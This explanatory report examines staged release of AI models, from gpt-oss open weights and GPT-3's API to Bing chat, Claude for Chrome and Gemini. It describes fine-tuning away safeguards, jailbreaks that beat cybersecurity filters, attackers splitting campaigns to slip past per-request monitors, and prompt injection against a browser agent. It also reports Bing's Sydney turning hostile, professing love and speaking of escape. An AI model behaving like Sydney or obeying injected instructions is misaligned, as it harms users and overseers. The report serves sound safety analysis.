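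Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Only one attempt has to succeed. If each serious attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of m attempts works is 1 − 0.99^m, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99.99% for 1,000. A developer should therefore assume that a version without safeguards will exist, and test what that version could do.

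OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They took the part of a well-resourced attacker and trained the model to stop refusing. They then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. They also trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden string to find.

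The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss models with other open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. The retrained models generally did worse than o3. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were both already available to download, scored about the same. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

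Outside experts reviewed the method before the release, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. The company postponed the launch twice. When it announced the second delay in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed to run more safety tests because nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released them on 5 August.

OpenAI's fine-tuning test is much better evidence of what attackers could do than a test of the shipped model, since few attackers have OpenAI's expertise and computing power. Unlike a late test of WizardLM-2, it could also have stopped the release, because OpenAI finished it before publishing the weights. But the estimate covers only two fields and the techniques of mid-2025. Attackers can combine the same weights with better training methods and tools for as long as copies exist, so the worst case can get worse after the test. Casper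 and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

Comparing each new model with what people can already download can also hide a large cumulative increase in capability if every developer does it. If each of ten successive releases is 10% more capable than the last, no single step looks large, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as capable as the one that preceded the first. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, because a hosted model's filters and account bans reduce some of the risk.

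### The arguments over open weights

The strongest practical argument for open weights is that outsiders can examine the model itself. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, which an API does not provide. After DeepSeek published its R1 model, for example, independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Vijil could test WizardLM-2 within days without Microsoft's permission.

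People who run a model themselves can also keep sensitive data on their own premises, adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect, and decide when it changes. A hospital that uses a hosted model depends on the provider's release schedule, and the provider may edit the system prompt overnight. If the hospital runs downloaded weights, it can keep the version it has tested until it is satisfied with a new one. Each organisation that deploys an open-weights model can therefore run its own canary release, although the developer no longer can.

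Most organisations will not be that careful, and attackers won't try to be. The developer can't see what people do with the copies, suspend an account or force users to install a fix. A flaw in a popular base model can therefore persist in many products. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

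Wide scrutiny makes up for only part of this loss. Outsiders may well find a fault in an open model sooner than in a hosted one, but users still have to install the fix. People affected by an ordinary fault, such as poor answers in one language, have a reason to install it, but someone misusing the model wants to keep the fault that makes the misuse possible.

Toh and Jain conclude that less capable models should be open and that nobody should be able to download the most capable ones. Tse and colleagues are more permissive in their framework, a joint project of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai. They would publish a model in full if the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards. They recommend restricting or staging access to riskier models and suspending the release of any that cross a red line.

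Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more. In cybersecurity, both can use the same model to find flaws. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to block every route. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term. Defenders have a better chance if they get the capability first and have time to use it.

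That head start is short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If these gaps persist and the developers of open models keep publishing their best work, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model will appear in a downloadable one about half a year later.

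### Staged access before the weights

A developer can let some people use a model before publishing it. How closely this resembles a canary release depends on what those people receive. Meta released Llama, its next model after Galactica, on 24 February 2023 and required researchers to fill in a form to get the weights. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

A hosted preview is safer because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Z.ai used one in August 2026 for GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, while giving selected security partners access. Z.ai then opened API access before releasing the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models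 in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Z.ai also ran a preview with a much less select group of users. A model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, before anyone outside Z.ai knew who had made it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then confirmed it was GLM-5.3 Flash and released the weights. An anonymous preview like this samples ordinary use better than a partner programme does, because people choose the model for their own work and don't know who made it.

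If a hosted preview handles 20,000 conversations a day for two weeks without a particular fault, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on that fault's rate at 3/280,000, or about 1 in 93,000. This assumes that someone would have noticed every failure and that preview users resemble later ones. If the fault appears, the developer can correct the model before anyone has a copy. A preview can therefore provide much of the benefit of a canary release for faults in the unmodified model.

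A preview reveals much less about deliberate misuse. An attacker who knows that the weights will be out in two weeks has good reason to wait, because the developer can monitor how people use the model during the preview but not after they download it. Casper and colleagues mention that the developer could learn more by letting preview users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, with the training data largely unrestricted, to see realistic misuse before the weights are out. This would show what some users try to turn the model into, but probably not what the most careful attackers intend.

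Casper and colleagues also discuss technical compromises between hosting a model and releasing its weights. One is to keep some of the model's layers on the developer's servers while users run the rest. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and nobody yet knows how hard that would be for a large model. Another is to publish the model encrypted and have users send their inputs to the developer to be encrypted to match, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and the largest gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

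When a model is good at hacking, the delay also gives people time to repair software before attackers have the weights. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Two weeks is very little time to fix that many flaws, and many organisations that use the software would still have to install the fixes. A longer preview would have given them more time, but it would also have kept the weights for longer from defenders who wanted to run the model themselves.

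## API-first release: GPT-3 and the hosted models that followed

In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 without releasing its weights. It opened its API on 11 June as a private beta, in which approved developers could send GPT-3 any text and get a continuation back. Early customers included the study app Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by late September, when it licensed the model to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

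In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would pay for research, and it would let small companies use a model that was too expensive for them to run. It would also let OpenAI respond to misuse by cutting off applications that turned out to be harmful. The company could not predict what people would build, so it thought it safer to start with a few customers and widen access over time.

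OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could be released to the public. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They worried most about applications that would turn any prompt into large amounts of text. A customer could reduce the risk by, for example, having a person check the output or limiting its length. OpenAI had published GPT-3's known biases, but it could not test products that did not exist yet, and the review partly made up for that. However, reviewers learned how the customer intended the application to be used, and its users might use it differently.

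### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published, and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. The game attracted more than 20,000 players a day.

Latitude's game AI Dungeon was a risky application by the standards of OpenAI's review, since players could type anything and the product was whatever the model wrote back. But OpenAI used the game in its marketing. It also exempted Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that most customers had to use, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

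OpenAI says that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were getting AI Dungeon to write sexual scenes involving children. But Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed such stories among the ones that players had published, and took the matter to OpenAI. GPT-3 had been running the game for about nine months by then. If the number of daily players held steady, they had made more than five million visits in total, counting one per player per day.

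Wired reports that players had complained online since AI Dungeon's early months, when it still ran on GPT-2, that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenarios. Anyone who had read the game's forums before July 2020 could have known to test for this. OpenAI's announcement of the API listed harassment, deception, radicalisation, astroturfing and spam as examples of misuse. After two years of running the API, OpenAI wrote that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most.

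The players were only partly responsible for the game's unsafe scenes. Latitude had fine-tuned its model on stories it had not screened properly, and players found unsafe material among them. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but the game still produced unsafe scenes unprompted, so the company concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe text. A red team might well have found the problem by playing the game for a few days, whereas a benchmark of GPT-3 alone would have missed whatever the fine-tuning added.

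OpenAI had the control it had wanted in 2020. It could demand a change and shut off the model if Latitude refused. Latitude could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games, or build its own in a hurry. It began testing its own filter on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business. The filter raised warnings over phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Latitude's system also banned some players by mistake, including some for text the model had written. To comply with OpenAI's policy, Latitude's staff read flagged private stories until August, which angered players further. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude would now have to use OpenAI's filters.

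OpenAI could make its customer, Latitude, act within weeks, which it could not have done while the game ran on downloaded GPT-2 weights. But the mitigation was crude because OpenAI had no earlier version it could restore to fix the problem, and the filter's designers had little time to test it. Latitude later changed its main AI provider.

### What an API hides from the tester

An API customer chooses the model's purpose, writes the system prompt, decides which tools the model can use, and brings in the users. The same model may answer children's homework questions for one company and issue refunds for another, and a mistake has very different consequences in each case.

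After launch, the provider sees requests but may not know who sent them, because a single customer's account can carry messages from thousands of people. OpenAI's partial solution is a safety identifier, a code that the customer attaches to each end user's requests. If OpenAI's systems detect suspected hacking, the company can use the identifier to suspend the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the customer's whole organisation, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which would cut off the customer's other users too.

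Data-retention terms can further limit what a provider can review. Some customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. This protects confidential work, but it also means nobody can read the conversation afterward. Automated classifiers can still check each request as it passes through, and OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests from these customers in addition to suspending accounts.

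That is a serious limitation because the classifiers make many mistakes. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from early 2026, OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity monitor caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged on a deliberately difficult test set, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were real violations. A human reviewer with access to stored conversations can separate the real violations from the false alarms. The system card also mentions attackers who split a hacking campaign into small steps that each look harmless. Checking each request separately will probably miss these attackers, and finding the pattern afterwards requires a record of their requests.

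Data retention also affects how developers test the next model. When Williams and colleagues replayed past conversations at OpenAI, they left out API traffic. Anthropic set a 30-day retention rule for its model Fable 5.

### Dated versions

API providers commonly put a date in the name of each model version and keep older versions running alongside new ones. They also offer an undated name, or alias, which they can point at a newer version at any time. Customers who use the alias get the new model the day the provider makes the switch, while customers who request a dated version stay on it until they choose to move.

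Each customer can therefore run its own canary release. A tutoring company could send 5% of its pupils to the new version and compare the share of correct explanations in the two groups. The provider could not easily run this test itself, because it doesn't know what counts as a correct explanation in that company's course. If the new version does worse, the company can postpone the update, or adapt its system prompt to the new model and test again.

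The main difficulty is that most customers have far less traffic than the provider. Detecting a rise in the rate of serious faults from 0.10% to 0.15% takes 78,000 conversations per version. A company with 2,000 conversations a day would need 78 days to collect that many if it split its users evenly between two versions, and more than two years if it used a canary release that sent 5% of users to the new version.

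The customer may not have that long, because providers retire old versions to free processors for newer ones. The provider announces a date after which requests for the old version will fail. OpenAI switched off the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. With six months' notice, the 5% canary in the example would have handled about 18,000 conversations by the deadline, less than a quarter of the number it needed. After that date the customer can't roll back either, and has to use a version the provider still offers or switch providers.

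A dated model name guarantees only that the weights stay the same. The provider can still change the software and hardware that run the model, and the safety classifiers around it. In August 2025, Anthropic's customers got worse answers from models whose weights had not changed.

### Anthropic's three bugs

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account of the episode, describes three separate faults in the systems that ran Claude, which overlapped for several weeks.

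| Fault | Effect | Models | Start | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The routing system sent requests to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer memory for text | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Engineers misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
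| New code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden compiler bug | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | 25–26 August | Rollbacks from 4 to 12 September |

The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more of them to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

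A fault that affects so few requests can reach that many users because each user sends many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 of them would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. In practice the requests weren't independent, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. As a result, some people had a terrible session while others noticed nothing.

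Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass the task. Another reason was that Anthropic did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served customers, and a test that always reaches a correctly configured server can't detect a routing fault.

Averages would also have hidden the fault. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers are bad, and a request sent to the wrong server has a 10% chance of a bad answer. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate of bad answers rises to 5.04%. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that rise would take about 4.7 million requests in each group. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate is 5.8%, and about 12,500 requests in each group are enough. Comparing the two kinds of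 server directly takes only about 430 requests from each. Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent infrastructure changes, so when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the load-balancing change.

The compiler bug was difficult to reproduce because the same prompt could fail once and then work, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely next words, and this method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in August, thinking they had fixed the cause. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method that was slightly slower.

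Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to find the bugs. Loosening these controls would weaken customers' privacy. Anthropic instead promised better tools for investigating the feedback that users send.

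Selling the model through several clouds complicated testing too. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs it on three kinds of chip. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the TPU misconfiguration did not affect either. Two companies using the same model in the same week could therefore have had quite different experiences, depending on the platform. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points out that engineers have to validate each infrastructure change on every platform and configuration.

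InfoQ also quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised Anthropic for an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and for planning to rely on more evaluations instead. He has a point about the compiler bug. A test that compared the approximate method with the exact one across many batch sizes might have caught it without anyone having to judge Claude's prose. It would not have caught the routing fault, which needed monitoring of live traffic.

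Anthropic listed two of the bugs on its status page on 9 September (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*), 35 days after the first one began. The fixes were comparatively easy because Anthropic controlled the servers. It rolled back the new word-selection code on Sonnet 4 even though it had not been able to reproduce the fault there.

The next long episode, in spring 2026, did not affect the API. The three changes that made Claude Code worse were all in the software around the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. They also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same software. A company that called the model directly and wrote its own system prompt avoided all three, because customers who take less of their product from the provider are exposed to fewer of its mistakes.

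Anthropic had tested the faulty system-prompt line for several weeks and seen no decline. When it later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of the evaluations showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now promises to run a similarly broad set for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with a waiting period to let problems appear.

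### Products before the API

In 2020, the API was OpenAI's cautious way to release a model, but by the end of 2025 the company had begun to treat its own products as the safer place to start. It released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December to paying ChatGPT users of Codex, its programming tool, and said API access would follow in the coming weeks. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) explains that the model was better at cybersecurity than any OpenAI had released before. It had not reached OpenAI's "High" danger threshold, but the company was planning as if each new model might.

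OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February, describes the model as the first that the company rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it to paid ChatGPT plans first, while it worked on making API access safe. Fortune (2026) reports that full API access would have let people automate the model at scale.

OpenAI could require everyone to log in to its own product. It could then count each account's suspicious requests over time, ask frequent users of risky functions to prove their identity, and redirect some requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. An API customer's users have no such account with OpenAI. The company planned to offer safety identifiers when the model reached the API, but customers would have to opt in.

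These account controls mattered because testers had already beaten the filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. In one campaign, red teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking it and found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test prompts. The UK AI Security Institute developed one of its own in about ten hours. OpenAI launched anyway, partly because it expected to detect and ban people who got past the filter. That argument is much stronger when the company can identify the account holder.

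GPT-5.5 followed the same order, with a much shorter gap. It launched on 23 April 2026, after nearly 200 early-access partners had tried it on real work. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), says that "API deployments require different safeguards" and that the company was still working on them with partners and customers. The model reached the API the next day, and OpenAI (2026) added a description of the API safeguards to the system card.

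Some of those safeguards use contracts to give OpenAI part of the visibility into API use that it has automatically in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes arrangements with customers that handle a lot of cybersecurity work or serve programmers. Some of these customers keep content that OpenAI's classifiers flag as a severe risk, so that OpenAI's staff can investigate. Others share what they know about threats.

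One day of product use could reveal only common faults, so OpenAI probably used the delay mainly to finish the API safeguards. Starting with its own products also gives OpenAI a brief commercial advantage over companies that build competing programming tools on its API.

The safeguards were still changing just before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided kept the institute from checking whether the final set-up worked. In separate campaigns with outside red teamers, the final set-up blocked every serious jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified. OpenAI still uses different cybersecurity safeguards in the API and in Codex, so an attack that fails in one may work in the other,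 and testers have to try both.

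## Waitlists and previews: Bing chat and Claude for Chrome

OpenAI asked early GPT-3 customers what they planned to build before it let them release anything. Microsoft didn't ask people how they planned to use the chatbot it added to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. Anyone could try a few sample queries, but the full version had a waitlist. Microsoft (2023) called this a limited preview and planned to expand it to millions of people over the following weeks.

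More than a million people signed up for the new Bing within 48 hours, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet*, and the waitlist soon grew to several million. By 22 February, Microsoft had given access to over a million people in 169 countries, according to its post *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. Microsoft dropped the waitlist in May, about three months after the launch, and called the next stage an "open preview". By then, users had held more than half a billion chats.

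Early users of the Bing preview did not know exactly which model they were testing. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in mid-March, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023) reports.

### Long conversations

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes a good deal of testing before the launch. The company began red teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022, testing the model without added safeguards. A team of experts then attacked Bing chat in many rounds, and other testers looked for ordinary weaknesses. Microsoft also automated some of the testing. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, a second model simulated the user, and GPT-4 graded the results. Some of this automation may have come after the launch,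 since Microsoft was describing an updated version in April.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, published on 15 February, reports that after 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft thought that long chats made the model mix up which question it was answering, and that it sometimes mirrored the user's tone. The company expected most people never to see this because it took a lot of prompting, but a few sessions had already lasted two hours.

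Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had a long conversation with the chatbot. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and produced messages about loving Roose and wanting to escape the search engine. The newspaper put the story on its front page, as Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*.

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A turn was one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* justifies the limits on the grounds that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

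Users asked for longer chats almost immediately, and Microsoft raised the limit in small steps. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* announced the first increase, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023), Digital Trends (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported later ones.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
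| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 17 February | no cap | no cap |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

Microsoft wrote that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate chats. That is a weak excuse, because the 1% of conversations that had 50 or more messages were not rare. Suppose that one in ten of these long conversations turned hostile, and no others did. The fault would appear in 0.1% of all conversations, so testers would need about 3,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. They would need only 29 if every conversation had 50 or more messages. A few testers told to keep talking all afternoon would probably have found the problem within a week.

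The waitlist limited how many people could use Bing chat, but each of them could talk to it for as long as they liked and publish the result. Publicity from a preview can therefore reach many more people than the preview itself. Bing's publicity mostly hurt Microsoft and probably sped up its response.

The cap was a blunt mitigation because it also interrupted people who were using long chats for ordinary research. Microsoft also made the chatbot end the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Neither change explained why the model behaved as it did. But raising the cap gradually amounted to a staged rollout by conversation length, which would have been a good way to start. If Microsoft had launched with five turns and moved to six, eight and ten as the evidence came in, the product would have been duller for the first million users, but Roose's conversation would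 have been much shorter.

### The earlier trials in India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had already been testing outside the lab for more than two years, starting in India in late 2020 with a chat feature that was based on earlier models and also called Sydney. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* also mentions a trial in Indonesia.

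On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after being compared with another robot. Its replies included "you are irrelevant and doomed", and when the user threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would listen. The customer service representative who replied to the complaint did not seem to know which product the user meant. Mollman could not confirm the quoted replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what users in other countries saw three months later.

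Semafor reported that another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said after the launch that nobody had complained of such behaviour during a year of trials in several markets. He later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some reports.

The trial produced the evidence, but nobody who could act on it read it in time. A canary release would have had the same problem if it had tracked only error rates and thumbs-up ratings. Someone has to read the complaints, including those posted on a general support forum under the wrong product name.

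There is also a dispute about whether the trials should have gone ahead. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that it had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for GPT-4. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested the new Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He also said that the board then heard that Bing was acting strangely towards users and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

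Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, according to a New York Times report republished by NZ Herald. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the early 2023 release. But Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Madhyamam also summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that the test had bypassed the board and that OpenAI had advised against it.

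At least some people in India probably used an early GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it, though the review should have come first. The complaint of November 2022 may still have been about an older model, because Microsoft was running those there too. OpenAI also warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange replies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. If the report is right, the behaviour of February 2023 can't have been a complete surprise.

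### Who joins a waitlist

In a message that BetaNews reproduces, Microsoft marketing executive Yusuf Mehdi said people would get in sooner if they made Bing and the Edge browser their defaults and installed the Bing app, so the early users were not chosen at random. Willison installed a preview of Windows inside other software just to run Edge and move up the list, without knowing whether it would help.

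The first users were therefore a mix of loyal Microsoft customers and people eager to try a chatbot. Microsoft reported that 71% of them gave the AI answers a thumbs-up. The figure might well have been lower among people who had never chosen Bing.

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people in a sample differ from the people it is supposed to represent. If a preview's users are divided into groups, and group k makes up a share wₖ of them and has a fault rate rₖ, the preview's overall fault rate is Σwₖrₖ. If the same group makes up a share vₖ of the later audience, the later rate is Σvₖrₖ.

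As an invented example, suppose users are either experimenters or ordinary searchers, and experimenters have 80% of the conversations in the preview but only 5% after the full launch.

| Fault | Rate among experimenters | Rate among ordinary searchers | Overall rate in the preview | Overall rate after launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile reply in a long chat | 1% | 0.01% | 0.80% | 0.06% |
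| Person acts on a wrong answer | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28% | 0.96% |

The preview overstates the first fault about 13-fold and understates the second more than threefold. Experimenters are good at finding strange behaviour, and Microsoft learned from them that people used the chat for social entertainment, which it had not fully expected. But someone who joined a waitlist to test a chatbot probably checks its answers more carefully than someone who has trusted search engines for 20 years.

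A company can correct for this if it measures each group's rate separately and reweights the results to match the later audience. It can't do so for a group missing from the preview, such as people who would never sign up for one. It also can't correct for a harm it doesn't observe, and a company that runs a search engine usually can't tell when someone has believed a wrong answer and acted on it.

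### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic began a preview of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets the model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms on the user's behalf. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a preview starting with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's expensive Max plan, invited through a waitlist. That was about a thousandth as many people as Microsoft admitted to Bing chat in two weeks. Access was still much looser than in the vetted partner programmes that Anthropic later used for its most dangerous models.

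The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that an AI agent will follow them. A successful attack could do lasting damage by making the agent delete files, steal data or spend money, whereas Bing chat's worst replies were only text.

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested 123 cases representing 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% of the time with them. In a separate set of tests covering four types of browser-specific attack, the mitigations reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero. All these tests ran in an autonomous mode in which Claude asked for fewer approvals than it did by default.

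Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product without complete protection could ever be a good idea. He acknowledged that the default settings required much more user involvement. People had to give the extension access to each site and confirm risky actions such as purchases. Anthropic also blocked some categories of site, including financial services, and asked for testers whose computers were not safety-critical.

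The number of people harmed depends on how many people use the agent as well as on the attack success rate. If each user's agent opens 1,000 pages a month and one page in 10,000 contains an attack, a thousand users would encounter 100 attacks a month, and about 11 would succeed at the 11.2% rate. With a million users, about 11,000 would succeed. Keeping the pilot small therefore protected people even though the defences were poor.

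Anthropic argued that internal testing could not reproduce the full complexity of real browsing, including the requests people make, the sites they visit and the way malicious content appears in practice. A pilot of 1,000 people can show a lot about the requests and the sites, but probably much less about attacks, because few criminals will write one for a product that hardly anyone has. Excluding sensitive uses weakened the evidence further, since attackers would be most interested in the bank accounts that Claude could not open.

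In November 2025 Anthropic moved the extension from a research preview to a beta for everyone on the Max plan. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the full release on every paid plan in 2026. Claude can now also act without the user approving each step. A safety classifier compares each planned action with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. Separate detectors, called probes, scan web content for signs of an attack.

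By then Anthropic had retired the prompt-injection test it first developed for the pilot, because none of the test's attacks succeeded against the company's newest models, even without the probes and classifiers. The replacement test uses stronger attacks from professional red teamers, so the percentages in this table aren't comparable with those from 2025.

| Model | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded on the 2026 test |
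| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | None added | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None added | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | Current probes and safety classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Current probes and safety classifier | 0.3% |

These figures count only attacks that reached the model. Anthropic manually reviewed the attacks that succeeded against Fable 5 and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. The improvement is large, but the second row of the table shows that the best safeguards of November 2025, when Anthropic was widening access, would have let through a sixth of the attacks that red teamers had devised by 2026. Attackers may similarly find ways past the current safeguards that the 2026 test doesn't include.

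Anthropic adds successful new attacks to a library that it uses to train later models. The attacks come from its own automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. The announcement doesn't give the share from each source, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pilot and how much from better laboratory testing.

### An experimental label without a cap

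Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone with a free Gemini account could use it, with usage limits. Google had not yet published a model card, which describes a model's tests and known risks. Critics said this broke the company's promises to governments to be open about safety testing. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that experimental releases were a limited way to gather feedback before a full launch. Doshi said Google had already done safety testing and red teaming, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared in mid-April, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised it as meagre. Google's explanation would be reasonable for a pilot with 1,000 people, but calling a free public product experimental does not reduce the number of people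 who encounter its faults. Since Google had finished some tests before the release, it could have published those results on the first day.

### The argument over learning from public use

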